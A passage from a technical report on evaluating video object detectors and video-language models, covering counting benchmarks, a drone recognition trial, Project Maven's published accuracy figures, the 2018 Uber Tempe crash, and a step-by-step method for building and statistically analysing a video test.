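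Checking captions by hand is slow, but software is not yet a reliable replacement. BLEU-4, a standard score based on shared word sequences, would rank a random accepted overview above a random rejected one 51% of the time, which is about chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging from the video itself, would do so 56% of the time, although it counted errors in the windows as well as in the overview. The judge in ARGUS had an easier task because it only compared two texts. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) provides 2,000 cases for testing automatic judges, including invented objects and wrong counts.

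### Counting objects

A count reveals missed objects that a general description can hide, since "several vehicles" may be true whether the model registered three or nine. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) introduces 2,600 synthetic five-second clips, each with 5 to 50 identical cubes or spheres. The objects stay still while the camera turns, and each model receives ten frames.

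Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number in 27.6% of clips and GPT-5.4 in 25.7%. People who saw the same ten frames were right 90.8% of the time on a subset of 104 clips, so the frames contained enough information. 70.5% of GPT-5.4's answers were within 10% of the true number. That accuracy may be enough to estimate the size of a crowd but not to check whether one vehicle has left a convoy.

Accuracy depended heavily on the number of objects. GPT-5.4 was right in 95% of clips with five objects but only 7% of those with 20. LLaVA-Video-7B was right in 95% of clips with 20 objects and 94% of those with 50, but only because it kept repeating a few numbers. It answered 20 in 716 of the 2,600 clips and never answered 40. Its accuracy would have looked almost perfect in a test where every clip had exactly 20 vehicles.

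In long videos, the model also has to find the objects and avoid counting the same one twice. In *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting*, Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to list or count objects, events and spoken references in 152 videos of more than 30 minutes, such as sports broadcasts and documentaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best counting accuracy, at 23.7%, compared with 83.0% for people. GPT-5 had the best F1 score on the listing questions, at 30.0%, compared with 78.6% for people. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

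The commercial models received about 128 frames per video. At the median length of 47 minutes, that is one frame every 22 seconds, so a car in view for ten seconds would appear in none of the frames more than half the time. But adding frames improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy only up to a point, and then accuracy fell. Asking models to list the items before counting them improved results slightly, for example from 20.5% to 22.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

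*The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) separates finding events from counting them. In one task, a Gemini model had to count how often a ball bounced. More frames at regular intervals helped only when there were few bounces. When the model instead received three frames around each bounce, the share of exact answers rose from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. The number of frame groups equalled the number of bounces, which may have given the model an extra clue. Even in the best case, nearly a third of the answers were wrong.

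### Small objects from the air

None of these caption tests focuses on aerial footage, which combines small objects with a moving camera. *Memory-Augmented Multimodal Large Language Models for Small Object Understanding* (2026) introduces the closest new resource, DroneEyes, a set of 2,140 high-definition drone videos with tiny targets outlined frame by frame. A model has to respond as the video arrives, without access to later frames. The user specifies the targets, so DroneEyes doesn't measure whether a model would mention them unprompted.

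Older drone datasets such as VisDrone have boxes around many small objects, but *SkyVLaM* notes that they generally lack text annotations. A tester can still compare the objects a model names with the labelled ones, but scoring a full description would require people to caption the footage first.

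## Field trials and incident investigations

A field trial exposes a recogniser to things that benchmarks usually leave out, such as an unfamiliar landscape, a cheap camera, or an operator who can switch the software off. But trials tend to be small, and few organisations publish their counts.

### A drone trial with three people

The drone maker AeroVironment developed the recognition software SPOTR to warn soldiers of people, weapons and vehicles. *Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations* (Clark, 2021) tested it at the US Naval Postgraduate School for use on small drones that special operations forces (SOF) could carry in a rucksack.

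Clark scored detection and categorisation separately. SPOTR detects an object when it registers that something is there, and marks it with a white box. It categorises the object when it correctly labels it as a person, weapon or vehicle, and the box turns green. Categorising takes several detections of the same object, so Clark expected it to work only at shorter range. Detection alone is still useful to an operator because the white box shows where to look.

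All distances are slant ranges, measured in a straight line from the drone to the object. A drone 30 metres up and 40 metres away along the ground has a slant range of 50 metres.

The first tests ran on a powerful laptop, in a simulated copy of a US Marine Corps urban training site. SPOTR found every object at distances up to 40 metres, 90% at 50 metres, 44% at 60 metres and 22% at 80 metres. At 60 metres it also began to label buildings as vehicles.

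The result at 60 metres is uncertain because the thesis reports it inconsistently. The 44% comes from the text, but a results table shows SPOTR detecting 90% of people at 60 metres and categorising 90% at 50 metres. Both could be right if the 44% refers to categorising, in which case SPOTR would have boxed nearly everybody at 60 metres but labelled fewer than half of the objects. However, the text describes the same series of percentages partly as detection, so it is unclear whether SPOTR missed most of the objects or detected them but failed to label them. The text also reports results at up to 100 metres, although Clark says elsewhere that the simulation limited the slant range to about 75 metres.

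The second series still used simulated scenery, but SPOTR ran on a Jetson TX2, a processor small enough for a drone to carry. It found every person at 20 metres but detected weapons poorly, even at 10 metres. It detected none of the six weapons in one area and two of up to 13 in another, and it categorised neither of those two. However, the results table lists 90% weapon detection at 10 metres in the second area. The text is probably more reliable because it gives actual counts.

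Clark attributes the shorter ranges in this series to the weaker processor. The experiment can't establish this, because SPOTR also used a different detection model, trained for people and weapons instead of people and vehicles. A slower processor running the same model would normally draw the same boxes but less often, which should matter little when the drone is hovering. The laptop's model could not recognise weapons, so there are no weapon ranges to compare with SPOTR's.

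The live trial suggests another explanation. SPOTR ran on the same type of processor there and detected both imitation rifles in view from 10 metres. AeroVironment had trained it on real footage, and the simulated weapons may have differed too much from that footage for SPOTR to recognise them.

The live trial took place in May 2021 at a scout camp in Virginia. A small quadcopter filmed three people, two of them carrying the imitation rifles, on gravel, among scrub and trees, and around buildings. SPOTR ran on a processor at the ground station, so the trial did not test recognition on board the drone. The table shows how many people it found at each range in the second simulation and the live trial, with the thesis's percentages converted into counts:

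| Slant range | Simulation, 13 people | Simulation, 6 people | Live, gravel | Live, scrub and trees | Live, buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 13 | 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 25 m | 13 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 30 m | 13 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 35 m | not given | 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 40 m | 10 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With three people in the test, each one detected or missed changes the detection rate by 33 percentage points. The 66% that the thesis reports at several ranges means the detector found two of the three. Even a perfect score is weak evidence, because a detector that finds people 37% of the time would find all three in about one test in 20. Testing the same three people in three places helps less than testing nine different people would.

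The summary figures are more favourable than the counts. Clark puts SPOTR's range in open areas at about 40 metres, but at that distance it found nobody on gravel and one person near the buildings. The results table gives its detection rate at 25 metres among scrub and trees as 90%, but the text gives 66%.

Clark concludes that SPOTR met its 90% accuracy requirement, but it did so only at what the thesis calls the optimal range, 20 metres for people and 10 metres for weapons. The project wanted 90% detection of people at 300 metres and of weapons at 200 metres. Clark recognises that the range was inadequate and expects a better camera to help. The drone's camera was equivalent to a wide-angle GoPro without zoom, which spreads its pixels over a large area. AeroVironment's engineers estimated that accurate detection needs 25 to 35 pixels per metre. At 30 pixels per metre, a person half a metre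 across covers 15 pixels, while a rifle five centimetres thick covers one or two.

Most errors in the live trial were missed detections. Once SPOTR detected a person, it could nearly always categorise that person at the same distance. Detection fell sharply when people walked into scrub or shadow, even with the drone 20 metres away. Tests on artificially degraded images might not reveal this, because blur and noise do not reproduce the effect of vegetation partly hiding a person.

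The trial could not measure errors over time, such as flicker, label switches and delayed detection. The drone paused at each five-metre step while observers compared the number of people detected with the number present. If a box appeared in only half of the frames during a pause, the observers might have recorded a success or a miss, depending on when they looked. The drone was also hovering during the counts, which gives a steadier picture than flying a search pattern.

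AeroVironment had also restricted the SPOTR software to categorising eight objects at once, to keep up the frame rate. In the laptop simulation, it detected up to 11 objects but categorised only eight. A ninth person would have had no label however clearly the camera showed them, so a tester would need to put at least nine people in front of the drone to discover the limit.

### Project Maven's published figures

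Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that began in 2017 by applying machine learning to drone video. Analysts could not keep up with the footage, and the software was meant to draw boxes around people, vehicles and buildings and label them.

Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) gives the earliest accuracy figures. A few days into a trial on video from a ScanEagle, a small drone, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. Just over a week in, the figure was about 80%. The team had updated the software six times in about eight days.

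The article does not explain how the software was scored. The 80% could be its precision, its recall, or the share of detected objects it labelled correctly. A buyer would need the recall to know how much the software missed. The footage may also have become easier during the week.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to the review, Maven first used its software on drone footage in Somalia, where special forces found it useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

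The two accounts may describe different sites or dates, since Government Executive places its trial in the Middle East. Both could also be true of the same software. For example, if 100 people and vehicles are in view and the software finds 80 of them but also draws 90 false boxes, it has detected 80% of the objects, but 53% of its 170 boxes are wrong.

The improvement from 60% to 80% may also have been specific to the trial site. Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw the project, told Government Executive that the trial area differed from the training footage, with more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the videos. He considered the first five days at a new site essential for adjusting the software. If the developers tuned it to one site, the 80% figure may not predict its accuracy when it first arrives at another.

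*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The review does not define success or say whether the models analysed video or still images.

It also reports that, long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, the software was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of an area ten kilometres by ten would produce 1,000 of them. The review again doesn't specify the type of imagery. Much of it was probably satellite imagery, because in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes the team gathering more satellite footage to retrain the models for Ukraine. The figure therefore can't be used as a false alarm rate for FMV. To convert it into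 false alarms per hour, a tester would need to know how much new ground the camera covers in an hour and how often the software repeats the same error.

The best-known mistakes are individual examples. In an interview on Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says that early models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. This report counts these as false alarms, not misclassifications, because the software labelled things outside the classes it was looking for. Operators stopped using the software as a result. An operator can see and dismiss a false alarm like the school bus, but nobody has a comparable list of the people and vehicles that the software missed.

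In some cases the software did better than people. During a live raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. But the team chose that recording because a person had been slow, and the published accounts do not give the number of false boxes that appeared on it. A fair comparison would also include recordings in which the analyst was faster than the software.

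These four accounts from 2026 all rely on Manson's reporting, so they do not independently confirm one another. Her interviews with the people who built and used Maven make the general pattern credible, but none of the accounts includes the counts behind the percentages.

Later publications cover speed more than accuracy. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, which combines object recognition with tools for choosing and assigning targets. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and developers worked with them to improve it. Probasco does not say how much worse it performed or what kind of footage it was analysing.

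*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system as labelling objects in live drone and satellite video by 2026. It reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but gives no error rate for the recognition software. The number of targets does not measure how many objects the software mislabelled or missed.

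Operators' decisions can't fill this gap. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If a tester counted every accepted detection as correct, any error the officer had overlooked would count as a success, and objects the software never boxed would be left out.

Running the software on the drone has been harder. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones she investigated. Maven's team adapted models for these drones using large amounts of data on Chinese vessels, and the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson attributes the disappointing outcome partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of drone, so the outcome does not measure recognition accuracy alone.

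### The 2018 crash in Tempe

An automated car records its software's output from moment to moment, so investigators can examine label switches that a field trial would miss. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019) reconstructed the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

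The car had cameras, but the NTSB's timeline attributes the labels to radar and to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so this was not a failure of video recognition alone. The case is relevant to video because the harm came from how the software handled a changing label, and a camera-only system could handle one the same way.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
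| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle (lidar) | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle (lidar) | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other (lidar) | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle (lidar) | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle (lidar) | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other (lidar) | stationary, partly in the car's path |
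| 1.2 | bicycle (lidar) | in the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its label and its earlier positions. If a person moves 1.4 metres across the road in one second, two positions are enough to estimate their speed and predict when they will reach the car's lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded under the old label. With only one position left, it could not estimate the object's speed and usually treated it as stationary.

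Even when a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the prediction was wrong. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would generally follow their lane, so it predicted that Herzberg would travel alongside the car instead of crossing in front of it. This rule did not apply to pedestrians away from a crossing. The software could predict their path from their observed speed if it kept detecting them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

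The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. Herzberg was roughly 110 metres away when the radar first detected her. A car at that speed needs about 28 metres to stop under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared. The car still had room to stop when the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, about 50 metres away. Only about 24 metres remained when the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact.

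The software then waited another second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. Like the rules described earlier that wait for several detections before reporting an object, it delayed the response, but here the wait began after most of the available time had gone. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

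The system would have scored well on several of the usual metrics. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and continued to track her, so its object recall would be 100% in a test that ignored labels. Frame recall would have reflected the wrong labels but not the switches between them. Those switches mattered because each one removed the information needed to estimate her speed. A video tracker that links only boxes with the same label has a similar weakness, since a switch from "car" to "truck" starts a new track.

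The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone as the probable cause, not the label changes. The contributing factors it cited included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators. The recognition errors explain why the software did not brake in time, but the operator was supposed to be ready for such errors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions when its label changed. When the company replayed the sensor data from the crash in simulation, the new version correctly classified Herzberg at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began braking more than four seconds before that time. This is good evidence that the changes dealt with the known failure. But the developers knew which case they had to solve, so the replay can't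 show how the new version would handle other people crossing in other places. The investigation can't give an error rate either, because it examined one fatal crossing and not the crossings that the same software handled safely.

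## How to build a systematic video test

Replaying a crash shows whether developers have fixed one known failure. To estimate how often a recogniser will fail in use, a team needs footage that it selected before it knew the results. This section uses the example of a detector for people and vehicles in drone video of the ground around a remote site. When the detector reports something, an operator gets an alert. Its results are invented to show the arithmetic.

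### Decide what counts as a failure

The team starts with a testable requirement: the system must alert the operator to every person or vehicle within two seconds of when it becomes at least 15 pixels long and half visible, with no more than four false alarms an hour. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* that without such a requirement, any behaviour by the system is acceptable and nobody can test it.

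The team also has to choose a confidence threshold, and the best one depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm and on how often people and vehicles arrive. Suppose that on flights set aside for tuning, a threshold of 0.5 misses 8% of arrivals and raises one false alarm an hour, while a threshold of 0.3 misses 4% and raises four. The team judges one missed arrival to be as bad as 200 false alarms. With one arrival an hour, the errors over 100 hours are as bad as 8 × 200 + 100 = 1,700 false alarms at 0.5 and 4 × 200 + 400 = 1,200 at 0.3, so 0.3 is better. With one arrival every ten hours, the totals are 260 and 480, so 0.5 is better even though each miss still counts as 200 false alarms. This site has about one arrival an hour, so the team chooses 0.3.

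Wrong labels need the same treatment. Calling a car a truck does little harm here because the operator will look anyway, but calling a person a vehicle could lead to the wrong response. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* describes a more formal method for automated vehicles. It uses a detector's confusion matrix to calculate the probability that the whole system meets a safety requirement.

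### Choose clips by condition

The team picks six conditions that are likely to affect the detector: object size (three levels), background (three), movement, light, cover and compression (two each). That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations, too many to film. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every pair of levels at least once. Nine combinations are enough here:

| Size | Background | Movement | Light | Cover | Compression |
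|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | road | moving | dusk | in the open | light |
| small | scrub | moving | day | partly hidden | light |
| small | buildings | still | day | in the open | heavy |
| medium | road | still | day | partly hidden | heavy |
| medium | scrub | still | dusk | in the open | heavy |
| medium | buildings | moving | dusk | partly hidden | light |
| large | road | moving | day | in the open | heavy |
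| large | scrub | still | dusk | in the open | light |
| large | buildings | still | day | partly hidden | light |

*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) recommends this technique for models with many possible inputs. It cites evidence that most failures in ordinary software involve six or fewer interacting factors. This gives limited reassurance about the nine rows, because covering all six-way interactions here would take all 144 combinations. For example, the nine rows include no small object in scrub at dusk. Since people in scrub were hard to detect in the SPOTR trial, the team adds a tenth combination, with a small, still, partly hidden object in scrub at dusk under heavy compression. It films ten clips of each combination, 100 in all. Each clip lasts 300 frames, or ten seconds, and follows one person or vehicle.

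If the team selects from existing recordings, it should choose flights first and then clips within them. Frames chosen at random from the whole archive would come mostly from the longest videos.

The team compresses the test video with the encoder and settings of the actual video link. Choosing compression levels by a standard picture-quality score is risky. O'Byrne and colleagues found that one such score tracked detection fairly well on surveillance video, but *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) tested many and concluded that none was practical for judging detection on compressed video.

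The team also needs long recordings with nobody in view to measure false alarms per hour.

### Split the footage by flight

If software assigns 80% of all frames to training and 20% to testing at random, 96% of test frames will have a training frame immediately before or after them (1 − 0.2²). The detector will have trained on almost the same picture, often of the same car, so its test score will be weak evidence of how well it works on new footage.

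Each flight should be used entirely for training or entirely for testing. Two flights over the same car park on the same morning should go in the same set, because they show the same parked cars in the same light. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) trained and tested on separate days of video from a fixed street camera. If there is no clean split, the results should be labelled accordingly, as in *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video*, which calls its results on training images "leaked diagnostics" and does not present them as estimates of performance on new footage.

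Splitting the data by flight still tests the model only on places similar to those in training. Neumann and colleagues tested their model for judging detections on two sets of airborne FMV, one of the same type as the training footage and one of a different type. The drone team can do the same by keeping one site only for testing. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, which describes a method from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith, Martinez and colleagues also advise comparing the training data statistically with samples from the place where the system will be used. The team could then spot differences in object size or brightness before the first test flight.

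### Label every object for its whole time in view

The label for each person or vehicle contains:

- an identity number and a class
- the first and last frames in which it meets the size and visibility limits
- every interval when something hides it, with a note of how much is hidden and by what
- a box in every tenth frame, with software filling in the boxes between and a person correcting them.

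Labellers should work without seeing the detector's output, so that it does not lead them to miss the same objects. They should also watch the clip both forwards and backwards, because a distant car that is hard to notice when it first appears is easy to trace back from when it is large and clear.

Published labels contain many errors. For *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (2019), Zolfaghari Bengar, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues selected videos of cars, bikes and motorcycles from ImageNet VID and discarded about 25,000 frames, roughly 15% of the total, because labels were missing. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 frames of night-time street video from Scale AI, a company that also supplies makers of automated vehicles. Of the 469 boxes they received, 32 had the wrong class. They checked only the boxes Scale had drawn, so the count excludes any vehicles Scale missed.

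Labels for hidden objects are particularly unreliable. Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked KITTI, a widely used set of driving videos, against the rule that an object that disappears anywhere other than the edge of the frame must be behind something. They found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 sequences. Such errors change how many missed objects a test counts.

To measure agreement, two people label some of the clips independently. Suppose one finds 90 objects, the other finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. If they overlook objects independently, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. Together they found 98, so about two are missing from both lists. The true number missing is probably higher, because a person lying under a bush is hard for both of them to see. In staged flights, the team can avoid this problem by recording where it placed each person and vehicle.

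The labellers should also compare start times. If they typically disagree by 15 frames about when a car becomes visible in 30 fps video, the test cannot measure detection delays shorter than half a second.

### Fix the scoring rules before running the test

According to *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?* (2020), researchers choose criteria for scoring detection and tracking largely by intuition. A team that chooses them after seeing the results can, even without meaning to, pick the ones that make the detector look best. The drone team therefore writes down in advance:

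- the exact version of the detector, the size of the images it receives and the confidence threshold of 0.3
- the rule for alerts, which is three detections in five frames
- the overlap needed for a match, which is an IoU of 0.3, because the objects are small and the operator only needs to know where to look
- the treatment of hidden objects, which the detector does not have to report while less than half of them is visible
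- the pairs of labels that count as equivalent, such as "car" and "truck".

The team scores both the raw detections and the alerts. If an object appears in the detections but never triggers an alert, the problem is in the alert rule, and retraining the detector would not fix it.

### Record each error as an event

During the test, the team keeps a list with one row for each unbroken error. For the car that crossed the picture in ten seconds in the earlier example, the list might look like this:

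| Error | First frame | Frames | What the footage shows | Suspected cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| omission on entry | 1 | 45 | car 16 pixels long | too few pixels | enlarge the picture and rerun |
| flicker | 91 | 6 | camera turning | motion blur | sharpen the frames and rerun |
| misclassified as truck | 151 | 30 | car leaving the bridge's shadow | low contrast | brighten the frames and rerun |
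| badly placed box | 181 | 20 | strong shadow beside the car | shadow taken for part of the car | remove the shadow and rerun |
| omission before exit | 271 | 30 | blocky picture | compression | rerun on a less compressed copy |

The cause is a guess until the team tests it, which it can do with altered footage. If the detector still misses the car in a less compressed copy, compression was not the main problem. Each row also records any detection scores. A car that scored 0.28 for 30 frames and a car that never scored above 0.02 are both missed objects, but only the first might reappear at a slightly lower threshold.

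False alarms go in their own rows, with a ground location where possible. Twenty alerts from one oddly shaped rock are one problem to fix, although the operator has to deal with all 20. For a video-language model, the same list of labelled objects, without the columns for boxes and scores, can be a checklist for its captions.

### Report frames and objects, by condition

The main report gives frame recall beside object-level results:

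| Clips | Number | Frame recall | Alert within 2 seconds | Never reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 87% | 80 | 6 |
| Day | 50 | 93% | 44 | 1 |
| Dusk | 50 | 81% | 36 | 5 |
| Dusk, without the added combination | 40 | 86% | 32 | 2 |
| Added combination (small, hidden, in scrub) | 10 | 61% | 4 | 3 |

The most important result for the requirement is that 20 of the 100 arrivals got a late alert or none, which the frame recall of 87% does not show. Low light does not fully explain the poor results at dusk, because three of the five objects never reported at dusk come from the combination that the team added for its difficulty. A selection that covers pairs of conditions does not balance them perfectly, so a tester should check the individual combinations before blaming any one condition.

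Averages of box quality need similar care. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* warns that the average IoU of detected objects hides missed objects, because they have no box and so no IoU to lower the average.

### Work out how much the results can support

The 100 clips contain 30,000 frames, but frames from one clip show the same object against much the same background. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results within a clip are no more alike than results from different clips, and 1 if the detector is always right or always wrong throughout a clip. The number of independent frames that would carry the same information is:

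effective sample = (clips × frames per clip) / [1 + (frames per clip − 1) × ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 30,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.5), or about 200 frames. A team that treated all 30,000 frames as independent would report a recall of 87% with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 4.7 points.

Longer clips would barely increase the effective sample size. With 3,000 frames in each of the 100 clips, it would still be about 200 if ρ stayed the same. Doubling the number of clips would double it. Labelling money is therefore better spent on more flights than on more frames from the same flight.

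The team can estimate ρ from how much recall varies between clips. If the clips' recall averages 87% with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, ρ is about 0.5, because 0.24² / (0.87 × 0.13) ≈ 0.51 and the correction for clip length is tiny.

A method called the bootstrap gives a margin of error without a formula for ρ:

1. Draw 100 clips at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
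2. Calculate the score on the drawn clips, using all the frames in each.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing individual frames would repeat the error of treating them as independent. If four clips come from each of 25 flights, the team should draw whole flights, because clips from one flight have the same weather, camera and site.

The bootstrap can't estimate uncertainty when the test finds no failures, because every redrawn sample will also contain none. The team can instead calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent clips is (1 − *p*)^100, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%. A perfect result on 100 clips therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% with the same confidence takes 299 clips without a failure,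 and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 2,995. At that confidence level, ten hours of video without a false alarm still allow a rate of about 0.3 an hour.

Results for single conditions are much less certain. If the detector has no failures in ten clips, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. In the added combination, it never reported three of the ten objects, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The difference between one unreported object by day and five at dusk may also be due to chance. If six failures fell at random among the 100 clips, a split at least that uneven would occur about 20% of the time. The team should film more clips at dusk before treating the difference as a finding.

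When two detectors run on the same clips, only the clips on which their results differ help show which is better. If the new detector finds three objects that the old one missed and misses one that the old one found, the net gain of two is weak evidence of improvement. Two equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in 62.5% of tests with four differences.

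### Checks that need no labels

Once the drone is in service, it will record far more video than anyone can label, but software can search the model's output for patterns that a real scene would rarely produce.

Kang and colleagues call such rules model assertions. An assertion is a short function that takes the model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is. They ran three on the street video:

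- *flicker* looks for an object that disappears and soon returns
- *appear* looks for an object that shows up only briefly
- *multibox* looks for three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily.

A hand check of 50 randomly chosen flagged cases per rule found detector errors in 96% of the cases flagged by *flicker*, 88% for *appear* and 100% for *multibox*. With only 50 cases per rule, these figures are approximate, and the true value for *appear* could lie between about 76% and 95%. Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. Some of the errors the rules caught had higher confidence than 94% of the detector's boxes, so a search for low-confidence detections would have missed them.

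These percentages measure precision, not the share of errors that the rules find. One of Kang and colleagues' tests suggests that this share can be small. They tracked objects through the video labelled by Scale and looked for changes of class, which caught four of the 32 labelling errors. The rules also need a high enough frame rate. Kang and colleagues did not use *flicker* on a driving dataset with two frames per second because the frames were too far apart.

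Flagged clips are good candidates for labelling and retraining, but the team cannot estimate an error rate from them, because the software selected them for looking wrong. The team needs randomly drawn clips for that.

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about what must hold over time. In an example from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the system must assign a class to a new object within one second and keep it until the object disappears. If that is too strict, the rule can require the right class in four frames out of five. A rule in *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* requires an object classed as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7 to remain a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames. A relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's position. Running both versions would help to sort the errors, because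 output that breaks only the strict one probably contains a label switch, while output that breaks both probably contains a missed object.

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that checks such rules while a system runs. One of their rules is:

if an object now has confidence above 0.8 and is away from the picture's edges, then the same object was in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7

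The edge condition prevents an alarm when something enters the view normally. The rule can also catch some late detections, since a car first reported in the middle of the picture was probably visible earlier. But it would also flag a person stepping out of a building, which is not an error.

Another of their rules requires at least 30% of an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame. A 12-pixel car breaks this rule if it moves more than 8.4 pixels between frames, which can easily happen when a drone camera pans. The drone team would have to correct for camera movement or lower the 30% minimum. Checking a frame with ten objects took about half a millisecond, which is fast enough for video at 30 frames per second. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the tool in a driving simulator and reported its speed, but not how many errors it caught.

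Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues estimate errors by following each detection three frames forwards and three backwards. If the followed box lands where the detector found no object, the software marks that place as a possible omission. It then looks for the explanation of the whole pattern with the lowest total penalty. Each time an explanation overrules the detector, it adds 1 to the penalty, and so does each link between two places that are treated inconsistently.

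If the detector finds a car in every frame of a five-frame clip except the third, accepting that the third frame has no car contradicts four neighbouring detections and carries a penalty of 4. Calling it an omission carries a penalty of 1, so the software chooses that explanation. If the detector finds a car only in the middle frame of a seven-frame clip, accepting the detection carries a penalty of 6, because the car should also have appeared in the other six frames. Calling it a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, so the software rejects the detection. This is sensible for a stray box, but the software would also reject a real car that was detected only once.

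Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues developed the method to choose which frames to label for training. A detector trained on the 10% of frames it chose from their ImageNet VID subset reached 98.9% of the precision of one trained on all the frames. Choosing frames at random, with a minimum spacing between them, gave 97.8%. The researchers show examples of errors the method found but do not report how often its estimates were right.

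A tester can also measure stability on the detector's own tracks. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* divides the number of missed frames inside all tracks by the tracks' total length. It also reports the share of tracks with any gap and the time taken up by tracks shorter than three or ten frames. For the ten-second car, with a tracker that bridges gaps of up to ten frames, the first measure counts only six of the 81 missed frames. It includes the six-frame flicker but leaves out the 45 frames before the first detection and the 30 after the last.

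Two further methods estimate accuracy from single images. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) alters each image in several ways and measures how well the resulting boxes agree. In controlled tests on two sets of still images, its score matched F1 and two other accuracy scores more than 90% of the time. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares a detector's boxes before and after the detector removes duplicates, so it does not suit newer detectors that lack this step.

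### The object that no check can see

All these checks start from something the detector reported, so they cannot catch an object that it never reports. Such an object has no track to break, no label to switch and no neighbouring detection to follow. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* states that an object missed throughout has no effect on its scores. Detector B from the earlier comparison would pass every check for flicker because all its misses are on the same five objects.

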